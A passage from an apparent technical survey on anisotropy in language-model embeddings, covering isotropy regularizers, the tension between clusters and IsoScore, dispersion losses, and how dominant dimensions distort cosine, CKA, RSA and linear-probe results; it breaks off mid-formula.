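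Rudman and Eickhoff used a more direct test called I-STAR. They added a term based on IsoScore\* to the loss of the task,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{IsoScore}^\star),$$

and computed it on the token vectors of all layers together. A positive $\lambda$ rewards isotropy and a negative one discourages it. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, with values of $\lambda$ from −5 to 5 and five random starts. In all 27 combinations of model and task, the best setting had a negative $\lambda$.

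This agreement on the sign is hard to attribute to chance, but the gains over ordinary fine-tuning were small. I-STAR with a negative $\lambda$ beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations, did worse in five and tied in one, with an average gain of about 0.35 points. Some of this improvement could come from choosing the best of many penalty settings. The evidence that encouraging isotropy does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that discouraging it helps. CosReg, which mostly shifts the mean, scored below ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 combinations.

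The tasks included the STS Benchmark, where less isotropy helped BERT and DistilBERT slightly. In such fine-tuning, a trained output layer predicts the rating and can weight the directions as needed, so even a graded task may not require isotropy. I-STAR mostly changed the early layers, and the later ones stayed highly anisotropic even when the penalty encouraged isotropy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of an isotropic last layer.

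Rudman and Eickhoff also cite a 2018 paper on stochastic gradient descent to support their finding, but that paper concerns uneven noise in the gradients, not an uneven spread of embeddings. They acknowledge that results from fine-tuning may not apply to pre-training, where a model has far more time to adapt.

### Clusters, classes and dimensions

Mickus and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for these results. They argue that isotropy is incompatible with well-defined clusters, which a linear classifier tends to create. They measure clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points with the same label and $b$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other label. The silhouette is

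$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

which approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. A high silhouette needs short distances within each group, whereas isotropy, they argue, needs long distances between all pairs of points. They conclude that a set can have both only if no two points share a label.

The second half of the argument contains a gap. IsoScore rises with the cosine between the list of variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ and a list of ones,

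$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}} .$$

Mickus and colleagues keep the numerator, which is proportional to the sum of all squared distances between points, and leave out the denominator. They mention this among the paper's limitations, but the numerator alone does not measure isotropy, which requires the distances to be balanced across directions rather than large. Stretching a cloud of points along a single line increases the sum without limit but lowers IsoScore.

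With the denominator included, the result depends on the number of clusters. Suppose the data collapse to $k$ points in $n$ dimensions. After centering, $k$ points span at most $k - 1$ directions, so the effective number of dimensions is at most $k - 1$ and

$$\mathrm{IsoScore} \leq \frac{k - 2}{n - 1} .$$

The limit is 0 for two classes and 0.13 for 100 classes in 768 dimensions. With $n + 1$ classes it reaches 1, which is attained by a regular simplex, a set of points that are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. If each corner holds the same number of vectors, the variance is equal in every direction and the silhouette is also 1. Isotropy and tight clusters therefore conflict when there are far fewer clusters than dimensions, but not in general.

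Accurate classification does not require tight clusters either. A linear classifier can separate two round clouds in 768 dimensions with 99.9 per cent accuracy if each cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction and their centres are 6 units apart. The combined data has a variance of 10 along the line between the centres, which gives an IsoScore of 0.91. The silhouette is only about 0.01, because two points in the same cloud are already about 39 units apart. The earlier two clusters, 60 units apart, had an IsoScore of only 0.003, although a classifier would hardly do better on them. A strong conflict with isotropy appears only when training keeps pushing the classes apart after it has separated them.

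Mickus and colleagues ran experiments that encourage this. They trained a linear classifier together with the embeddings, adjusting the vector for each text or word directly for 1,000 steps, with no held-out data. IsoScore fell as the silhouette score rose, and the table gives the linear correlation between the two over training.

| Task | Starting vectors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | Sentence-BERT | −0.808 |
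| Inference between two sentences | Sentence-BERT | −0.878 |
| Part of speech | word2vec | −0.947 |
| Broad category of meaning | word2vec | −0.978 |

They found the same pattern with three sentence models on eight GLUE tasks, where every correlation was below −0.838. The two scores moved in opposite directions, but this doesn't show that one constrains the other, because any two quantities that change steadily during training are strongly correlated. All eight tasks also have only two or three classes. The gradient on each embedding is a combination of the class vectors, so a classifier with few classes adds variance along only a few directions. An experiment with more classes than dimensions would test the general claim.

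The argument nevertheless explains much of the evidence from fine-tuning, because most of the tasks tested have very few classes. It also fits Ait-Saada and Nadif's 2023 finding, which Mickus and colleagues cite, that highly anisotropic embeddings produced high-quality text clusters.

Even if classes need separate clusters, one can try to spread the vectors within each class. *Shrink the longest* (Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky, 2025) does this with a method from topology that joins the summary vectors of a batch into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines that connects them all. A selection step discards lines that are likely to be noise, and the loss rewards similar lengths among the rest. For classification, the method builds a separate tree for each class so that the loss does not pull the classes together.

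Kudrjashov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on CoLA and on paraphrase detection (MRPC). For RoBERTa on MRPC, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 0.83 to 0.61. Scores changed by at most 0.003 in either direction in three of the four cases, and rose from 0.575 to 0.588 for BERT on CoLA. The paper describes this as a slight improvement in generalization. The results are stronger evidence that the variance in embeddings can be spread considerably more evenly without losing accuracy, at least on two small tasks.

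### Spreading embeddings in language models

Predicting the next token is also linear classification, but with far more classes than dimensions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so the bound on IsoScore does not restrict it. Language models could therefore benefit from more widely spread embeddings even if binary classifiers do not.

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the average cosine distance between the final-layer vectors of different texts. It sorted 100,000 passages by perplexity and found that those a model predicted well had more widely spread vectors. The pattern held for Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen models and was stronger in deeper layers.

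This correlation could arise even if spread is not useful in itself. When a text is hard to predict, a model tends to favor common words, so its predictions for different texts are similar, and the vectors behind them probably are too. The main comparison is also between easy and hard texts for the same model, not between models that differ only in their spread.

A second experiment bears on the claim that classifiers collapse their classes. Li and colleagues collected 500 groups of 100 contexts. All the contexts in a group are followed by the same ten words, so they have the same correct next token. If training a linear classifier pulled each class towards a single point, the distances within these groups should have shrunk as Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters was trained. They grew, as did the distances between groups. This is evidence against literal collapse, but a general fall in cosines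 would raise both distances, so the groups may still have become tighter relative to the distances between them.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence. Li and colleagues report that a loss that pushes vectors apart improves perplexity, both within one domain and across domains. Liu and colleagues tested a similar loss on language-understanding tasks. For tokens $i$ and $j$ in the same passage, with an angle of $\theta_{ij}$ between their vectors, they add a small multiple of

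$$\log \sum_{i \neq j} \exp\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi\tau}\right)$$

to the usual training loss, where $\tau$ is a constant. As in SimCSE's loss, the closest pairs count most. The loss does not directly require equal variance in every direction.

They first continued training existing models on 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with and without the extra term. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks.

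| Model | Original | Continued training | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

The gains over ordinary continued training range from 0.7 to 1.5 points. For GPT-2, other strengths of the loss gave smaller gains of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the result does not depend entirely on the chosen strength. In LAMBADA, the benchmark closest to plain language modelling, models predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2's score rose from 32.4 with ordinary training to 34.0 with the extra loss.

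Liu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are better at language tasks because they resist condensation. In two model pairs, the dispersion loss closes less than a fifth of the gap between the smaller and larger model, which suggests that this is at most a small part of the reason. After ordinary continued training, Qwen3-0.6B scores 8.6 points below Qwen3-1.7B, and the dispersion loss closes 1.5 points of that gap. For the two GPT-2 models, it closes 0.7 of 3.6 points.

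When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, the loss also raised the average score from 34.84 to 36.01. Six tasks improved and four got worse. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by 7.4 points, well over half of the total gain, while WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fell by 3.5. Most scores are multiples of 0.5 per cent, which suggests about 200 questions per task and a standard error of about 3 points for each score. Without TruthfulQA, the average gain is 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise in a single comparison.

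## Errors the geometry causes in similarity-based analyses

Even where anisotropy does not harm a model, it can mislead researchers who compare the model's vectors to find out what it has learned. Raw cosines made late layers look as if they had lost the meanings of words, and make common words look less similar than people judge them to be. When researchers compare whole models, a single dimension can determine the result. Subtracting the mean is often not enough to correct these errors, because many of them come from unequal variance rather than the shared offset.

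### Late layers and word meaning

*All Bark and No Bite* lists several studies in which a model's last layers matched human judgments less well than earlier layers did. Bommasani and colleagues found little or no correlation with human ratings of word similarity in the final layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Zhang and colleagues studied BERTScore, which scores a machine translation by the cosines between its tokens and those of a human translation. Its agreement with human graders fell sharply in the last layers, so BERTScore uses vectors from an earlier layer. Davis and van Schijndel studied how people interpret sentences such as "Sally frightened Mary because she...", where most readers take *she* to be Sally. The middle layers of GPT-2 and TransformerXL reflected such expectations, but the final layers seemed to obscure them.

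For word similarity, standardization removed most of the decline. Such a decline can appear even when nothing has been lost. In layer 11 of BERT, the cosines from the 767 ordinary dimensions have a correlation of only 0.21 with the full cosines. If the ordinary dimensions' cosines have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings, and the rogue dimension's contribution is unrelated to the ratings, the full cosines have a correlation of 0.21 × 0.6, or about 0.13, with the ratings. In BERT's input layer, where no dimension dominates, the correlation would stay close to 0.6.

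Timkey and van Schijndel did not repeat the translation or pronoun tests with corrected vectors, so the declines in those tests may have other causes. BERTScore's use of an earlier layer is sensible as long as the metric relies on raw cosine, but that choice is weak evidence about what the last layers encode. Nelson Liu and colleagues also found in 2019 that BERT's middle layers did better than its final ones on language tasks. They trained classifiers on the vectors instead of comparing cosines, so a rogue dimension is a less likely explanation for their result.

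### Common words and the spread of their vectors

Cosine can also be biased within a single layer. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) tested whether cosine treats common and rare words alike in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. They used about 5,400 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset, in which experts had marked whether a word has the same meaning in both sentences. They averaged the word's vectors over the last four layers of BERT and estimated its frequency from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, which approximate BERT's training data.

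Cosine similarity fell as word frequency rose, both for pairs with the same meaning and for pairs with different meanings. Frequency alone explained 13 per cent of the variance in the first group and 14 per cent in the second. The effect remained when Zhou and colleagues controlled for number of senses, part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. They then classified a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training pairs. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, this rule classified 25 per cent of pairs as having the same meaning, while experts had judged 54 per cent to have the same meaning.

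A second dataset, with similarity ratings from 1 to 10, showed the same bias for pairs of different words, though frequency explained only 6 per cent of the variance. The finer scale makes it less likely that the experts' coarse labels caused the effect. However, when Zhou and colleagues predicted the ratings from cosine, adding frequency raised the explained variance only from 44.3 to 44.6 per cent. The bias therefore matters most when a study compares common words with rare ones or applies one threshold to both. It has less effect on the overall ranking of a mixed set of pairs.

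To find a geometric cause of errors in similarity estimates, one study took ten uses each of 39,621 words and computed the radius of the smallest ball containing each word's ten vectors. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of frequency, so the vectors of common words tend to be more widely scattered. Common words also tend to have more senses, but frequency still helped to predict the radius after controlling for the number of senses.

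Zhou and colleagues explain the bias with an argument in two dimensions. Suppose the vectors of one word fill a disc of radius $r$ whose centre $x_c$ lies at a distance $\|x_c\|$ from the origin, and the vector $w$ of another word points along the disc's edge. Seen from the origin, the disc covers an angle of

$$2 \arcsin \frac{r}{\|x_c\|} .$$

If the disc's centre is 2 units from the origin and its radius is 1, the disc spans 60 degrees. If people count uses as similar to $w$ when their cosine with it is at least 0.8, they include uses within 37 degrees of $w$, or 61 per cent of the disc's angle. With a radius of 1.5, the disc spans 97 degrees and the same threshold covers 38 per cent.

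The average similarity falls partly because the argument assumes that $w$ stays on the edge. For the disc to grow while its edge still touches $w$, its centre has to turn away from $w$, in this example from 30 to 49 degrees. Zhou and colleagues also say that the argument does not explain why two uses of the same common word have a low cosine. The wider scatter and smaller mean vectors that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found among BERT's common tokens are a simpler explanation, since both lower the average cosine between two uses of a word.

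Standardization applies the same scale to every word, so it cannot by itself give common and rare words the same spread. It might still remove part of the bias, because Zhou and colleagues used BERT's last four layers, where one dimension can dominate cosine, and Puccetti and colleagues found that the values of BERT's outlier dimensions depend on word frequency. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a different remedy, which discounts a vector's length according to the word's frequency, and reports that it effectively resolves the problem. The discount has to apply to the lengths in the denominator of the cosine formula, because shortening the vector itself would leave its cosines unchanged.

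### Comparing whole spaces

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by computing the similarity of every pair of inputs, such as sentences, within each system and then correlating the two tables of similarities. The systems therefore need not have the same dimensions. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provided software for comparing computational models with brain activity in this way, and *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019) applied the method to language models and brain scans.

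Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each dimension's mean and then computes the inner product of every pair of inputs within each space. Its score is the cosine between the two tables of inner products, and it runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks and showed that it equals

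$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i \mu_j (u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}} .$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances along the principal components of the two spaces. The vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ contain the inputs' positions along those components, scaled to length 1. A component that both spaces share contributes the product of its two variances, or the variance squared if they are equal.

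Suppose each of two models has one dimension with a variance of 900 and 767 uncorrelated dimensions with a variance of 0.6 each. The large dimension holds 66 per cent of the variance. CKA weights a shared component by its squared variance, which is 810,000 for the large dimension and 276 for all the others together, so the large dimension has 99.97 per cent of the weight. The table shows the results, given an unlimited number of inputs, when the models agree only on the large dimension or only on the small ones. Normalized Bures similarity, a related score, weights a shared component by its variance, not its squared variance.

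| What the two models share | CKA | Normalized Bures similarity | CKA after standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large dimension | 0.9997 | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| Only the 767 small dimensions | 0.0003 | 0.34 | 0.999 |

CKA already centers each dimension, which removes constant offsets, so the offset behind the narrow cone does not affect it. Centering does not reduce a dimension's variance, however, so a rogue dimension whose values vary widely can still distort CKA.

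Experiments confirm that CKA depends strongly on the largest components. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing the leading component from synthetic data lowered CKA with the original data from 1.0 to 0.27. By the formula, CKA after such a removal is the square root of the remaining share of squared variance, so the removed component must have held about 93 per cent of the total squared variance.

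The opposite failure occurs when a change matters but affects only small components. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERTs trained from different random starts. They also trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining components.

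| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier's accuracy had started at 80 per cent, and guessing gives 50. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one space to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Projection-weighted CCA, which is based on correlations between directions, was the most sensitive of the three measures but also too sensitive to chance. It placed layer 7 of one BERT farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model. Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes distance gave the best balance.

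In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and gradually changed it to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. When they maximized CKA, the noise matched the recordings' strongest component first and weaker ones only at very high scores. In one dataset, even with CKA near its maximum, a classifier read the animal's task less accurately from the altered noise than from the recordings.

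Kornblith and colleagues regard CKA's emphasis on large components as an advantage. They argue that networks learn along these directions first and that networks with different random starts develop similar ones. In ten image networks that differed only in their random starts, CKA matched each layer to its counterpart 99.3 per cent of the time, against at most 15.1 per cent for methods based on CCA. This is good evidence for CKA where the largest directions reflect what a network has learned about its inputs, but much weaker evidence for using it on a language model whose largest dimension mostly marks full stops or first positions.

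RSA is vulnerable in the same way if its similarities come from raw vectors. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to compute pairs of features, some easy and some hard. Easy features accounted for more of the variance even when a network had learned both perfectly. As a result, two networks that computed the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Euclidean distance and cosine gave similar results. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also points out that raw RSA and raw CKA change when features are rescaled or duplicated.

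Anisotropy can also make a model look unlike all the others in a comparison. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared how 12 models represent 21 emotions. RSA correlations between five of the six model families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The 1-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3, whose anisotropy was 0.997, had correlations of only about 0.20 with all the others. Jeong notes that linearly rescaling each table of similarities cannot help, because these changes do not affect correlation, and recommends reporting each model's anisotropy so that readers can interpret such outliers cautiously.

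The low correlations might reflect a few dominant dimensions or a real difference in how Gemma represents emotions. Jeong had already subtracted the mean over the 21 emotions, so the natural next test is to standardize the vectors before computing their similarities, which could change the result.

### Measuring what languages share

Whether a multilingual model seems to represent different languages in a common way can depend on the measure used. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared four measures on 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 1,012 sentences in ten languages. The models came from five families, including the mostly English OPT as a baseline. At the layers where sharing peaked, the average cosine similarity between random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

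CKA compares the models' vectors for sentences and their translations. Average neuron correlation (ANC) correlates each dimension's values for the sentences with its values for the translations. Interlingual local overlap (ILO) checks how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine come from other languages. The fourth measure, λ, keeps only the principal components that hold 98 per cent of the variance, fits a Gaussian to each language's tokens, and counts the tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own.

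To see which measure tracks cross-lingual transfer, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks and tested it in up to nine other languages. The transfer score in the table is the average result.

| Model | λ | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer score | Components for 98% of variance | Average random cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 20 | 0.86 |
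| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.95 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 | 0.99 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.99 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.99 |

The measures disagree most about XGLM. By λ it shares as little between languages as OPT, but by ILO it shares slightly more than the largest BLOOM. XGLM also transfers far better than OPT. CKA hardly separates the models, with every value between 0.58 and 0.73. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with the transfer score was 0.90 for ILO, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for λ and 0.14 for CKA. Only ILO's correlation persisted within model families.

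Holmström and colleagues tested ILO's sensitivity to the offset by subtracting each layer's mean and recomputing the score. The score changed by 0.003 on average and never by more than 0.010. A version of ILO based on whole sentences changed by up to 0.127, so the measure can be much more sensitive to the offset when the vectors are averages. Centering tests only for the offset, and standardizing the vectors would also have tested for dominant dimensions. ANC needs neither step because a correlation removes each dimension's mean and scale.

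In every model with a high λ, the calculation of λ kept only two components at the peak layer, out of 1,024 to 5,120 dimensions. Two is the minimum the method allows, so one may have been enough. OPT-6.7B has the same average random cosine as Qwen3-8B but needs 3,477 components. The models with a high λ therefore differ from the rest in how concentrated their variance is, not in how wide their cone is.

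In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, probes trained to identify a token's language fell to about chance accuracy when they used only the main components. Probes that used the remaining components reached 96 to 99 per cent. The language information had moved to directions that λ discards, so the models had not merged their languages. OPT and XGLM showed no such reversal. With ten languages and no information to distinguish them, a token would fit its own language best only one time in ten, which gives a λ of 0.9, almost exactly the score of Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B.

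Unequal variance is a more likely cause of CKA's narrow range than the shared direction of the cone, which is the explanation Holmström and colleagues give. They centred the vectors first, which removes a constant direction. The small number of sentences may also contribute. For unrelated spaces with an effective dimension of $P$, CKA on $n$ inputs is about $P/(n + P)$ instead of 0. With 1,012 sentences and an effective dimension of 500, CKA would be about 0.33. This bias could raise the scores of models such as OPT that spread their variance widely.

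A massive activation at the first token could produce the two-component pattern by itself. Suppose one token in 30 has a value of 3,000 in a dimension where the others have 0, and the remaining 4,095 dimensions each have a variance of 1. The large dimension then accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variance, although it does not distinguish ordinary tokens from one another. If the sample includes first tokens, λ would keep that dimension and discard nearly everything that identifies a language.

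Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a similar result for the vectors of a single text. If the first token's squared length is $M$ and the other tokens' squared lengths add up to $R$, the strongest direction holds at least $M/(M + R)$ of the total. If the first of 128 tokens has a vector 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 98.7 per cent, even if the other vectors point in entirely different directions. The paper also measures entropy, which is low when a few directions hold most of the squared length. When they removed the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, the entropy of the layers above stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, so the apparent compression of the text came mostly from that one token.

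### Checks for similarity studies

Four inexpensive checks would catch most of these errors:

1. Compute a baseline from random pairs in the same layer. In a study of individual words, the pairs should match the words under study in frequency. For CKA, one can shuffle the sentences of one language so that they no longer line up with their translations. Any similarity that remains comes from the small sample.
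2. Measure how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine, and how far the ranking of pairs changes without the largest contributors. For CKA, the relevant figure is each principal component's share of the squared variance.
3. Exclude the first token, and any other token with a massive activation, before computing means, variances or similarities. Little is lost, because Shi and colleagues found that once the spike forms, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input.
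4. Report the main result before and after a correction such as standardization. If the two differ, human ratings or another outside standard can help decide which to trust.

*Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) shows why the last check has to cover each condition separately. It compares cosines for noun compounds before and after standardization. For LLaMA 2, the rank correlation between the original and standardized cosines was 0.960 in natural English sentences but only 0.650 in neutral ones. For a multilingual Sentence-BERT, the correlation stayed between 0.952 and 0.976 for both sentence types in English and Portuguese.

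## What the geometry does to probes

A probe learns its own weight for each dimension, so it can discount a rogue dimension that would dominate cosine similarity. In an ideal case, this makes a linear probe completely insensitive to anisotropy. But most real probes have a weight penalty, limited training time and limited data, each of which makes the score depend on how variance is spread across dimensions. Probes that rely on distances or class averages are even more sensitive.

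### When rescaling changes nothing

A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ for each vector $x$ and predicts a class from it. Suppose one first transforms every vector to $x' = Ax + c$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. With $w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$ and $b' = b - w' \cdot c$,

$$w' \cdot x' + b' = w^\top A^{-1}(Ax + c) + b - w^\top A^{-1}c = w \cdot x + b .$$

Centering, standardization and full whitening are invertible affine maps, so every linear probe with a bias term on the original vectors has a counterpart on the transformed ones that gives each input the same score, and vice versa. If the probe has no regularization penalty and is trained to its optimum, these transformations change neither its loss nor its predictions. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) makes this point about standardization, and adds that most earlier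 work trained probes on raw activations.

This result does not apply to all corrections. All-but-the-top and truncated whitening delete directions, which no probe can recover. Scaling each vector to length 1 is not a linear map, but it seems to reduce probe performance only slightly. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that probes trained on unit-length vectors do almost as well as probes trained on raw ones, while probes given only the length perform close to chance.

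The result also fails for a probe that predicts the vectors from known properties of the input, rather than the properties from the vectors. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tests this on an image model. Standardization lowered the share of variance explained only from 0.181 to 0.175, but whitening all 768 components lowered it to 0.009. Whitening gives directions with almost no variance the same weight as the rest, and the known properties explain little of the variation in those directions.

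Another exception arises when a probe can separate the training classes perfectly, as it nearly always can when there are more dimensions than examples. Training can then always lower the logistic loss by making the weights larger, so the loss has no minimum. Gradient descent tends towards the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest weights, and which one that is depends on the scale of the dimensions.

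### Penalties on the weights

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Suppose a probe's score must rise by 1 for each standard deviation of some feature. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the weight has to be 10, which adds 100 to the sum. For a rogue dimension with a standard deviation of 30, the weight is 1/30, which adds 1/900, or 90,000 times less. The penalty therefore biases a probe trained on raw vectors toward the rogue dimension if that dimension has any correlation with the labels in the training data. After standardization, both weights are 1 and each adds 1 to the sum.

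Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the general rule. If $v_j$ is a probe's weight on principal component $j$ after whitening, and $\lambda_j$ is that component's original variance, a penalty of strength $\tau$ on the raw weights equals

$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j} .$$

Standardization only partly evens this out. In the earlier example of two standardized dimensions with a correlation of 0.8, the regularization penalty for using the weaker principal component is still nine times the penalty for using the stronger one.

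Holstege and colleagues tested probes on data with misleading cues, such as bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. A probe can't rely on the background for the photographs that break this pattern. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 13.5 points over raw vectors and by 23.6 points over standardized ones, so standardization must have lowered it by about 10 points. Their account does not explain this drop, since standardization had reduced the probe's reliance on high-variance directions, which should have helped. Whitening made no significant difference on BERT vectors for natural language inference, where the misleading cue was a negation word. Removing a probe's preference for high-variance directions helps only if the misleading cue lies along them.

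The preference can also be useful because, on raw vectors, the penalty keeps a probe from relying on weak, noisy directions. Whitening removes that protection, which may partly explain why Forooghi and colleagues found lower accuracy after whitening even on their largest datasets.

The same penalty setting can affect probes very differently across models because the scale of their activations differs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a fixed penalty would weigh at least 400,000 times as heavily on the Llama probe. Layers of a single model can also differ in scale, so a fixed penalty could by itself make probe performance rise or fall across layers. Choosing the penalty on held-out data avoids most of this problem.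 *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) found that the software's default penalty lowered a probe's score by 3 to 4 points in every setting.

### Slow training and the Mamba collapse

Unequal variances also slow training. With squared loss and plain gradient descent, each step multiplies the error along component $j$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_j$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_j$ is the component's variance. Training diverges if $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance. If one component has 10,000 times the variance of another and $\eta$ is half this limit, halving the error along the lower-variance component takes about 6,900 steps.

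A shared offset has the same effect unless one subtracts it first. In a set of unit-length vectors with an average cosine of 0.9999, the mean has a squared length of 0.9999 and the total variance is 0.0001. The variance along any single direction is therefore at most about one ten-thousandth of the offset's squared length. Adam's per-dimension step sizes help when individual dimensions differ in scale, but they help less when the offset is spread across many dimensions.

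Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, found vectors of this kind in Mamba, a language model that reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state instead of using attention. They froze a 130-million-parameter Mamba and trained a small neural network on its vectors for ten epochs. The vectors came from the raw final state, the model's output at the end of each 32-token patch, or the average of all outputs. They used RoBERTa as a reference.

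The table gives accuracy on SST-2 (whether a film review is positive or negative) and MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases). For CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), it gives the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for a probe that always gives the same answer. Wagh and Singh measured the average cosine on a separate set of sentence pairs.

| Vectors | Average cosine | SST-2 | CoLA | MRPC |
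|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, raw final state | 0.9992 | 79.0 | 0.000 | 69.9 |
| Mamba, patch outputs | 0.9999 | 80.5 | 0.246 | 73.0 |
| Mamba, average output | 0.9966 | 84.4 | 0.253 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, first token | 0.9985 | 82.8 | 0.265 | 70.9 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.9839 | 87.7 | 0.475 | 76.6 |

On CoLA, the probe on the raw final state classified all 1,043 validation sentences as grammatical, including the 322 that were not. Wagh and Singh conclude that the probe's input was effectively constant and gave it nothing to learn from. Their other results contradict this. The patch outputs have an even higher average cosine, yet the probe on them reached 0.246. In a single run, the probe on the raw state also reached 79.0 per cent on SST-2, where guessing gives about 50, so the state does distinguish sentences.

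As evidence that the state barely varies, Wagh and Singh note that its first coordinates differ only in the fourth decimal place between a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement. But those coordinates are only about 0.003, so a difference of 0.0001 is about 3 per cent, and standardizing the coordinates would enlarge it to an ordinary size.

The probe began with a LayerNorm, and Wagh and Singh report that training became unstable without it. However, LayerNorm does not remove a shared offset, and they did not try subtracting the mean or standardizing each dimension over the training set. The CoLA result is therefore good evidence that this training procedure failed, but weak evidence that the final state lacks information about grammar.

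### Differences of means and their correction

A popular alternative to training a probe is to subtract the mean vector of one class from that of the other and score new vectors along the difference. This needs no optimization, but a rogue dimension can ruin it. Suppose the true means of two classes differ by 2 in one dimension, where each class has a standard deviation of 1. A second dimension has a standard deviation of 30 and is unrelated to the classes. With 50 examples per class, the sample means in the second dimension will typically differ by about 6 by chance, so the measured difference is about (2, 6).

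The usual measure of such a direction is the AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. Here it is 0.51, barely better than guessing, and standardization raises it to 0.92. Collecting more data is a poor remedy, because it would take about 400,000 examples per class to reduce the noise the rogue dimension adds to the score to the level of the informative one. Nearest-neighbour probes have a similar problem, because the rogue dimension adds 1,800 to the average squared distance between two vectors, while the difference between the classes adds only 4.

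Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the difference of means to find a direction for truth in Llama 2, along with a correction for data like the training set. If $\Delta$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance matrix within the classes, the corrected score is

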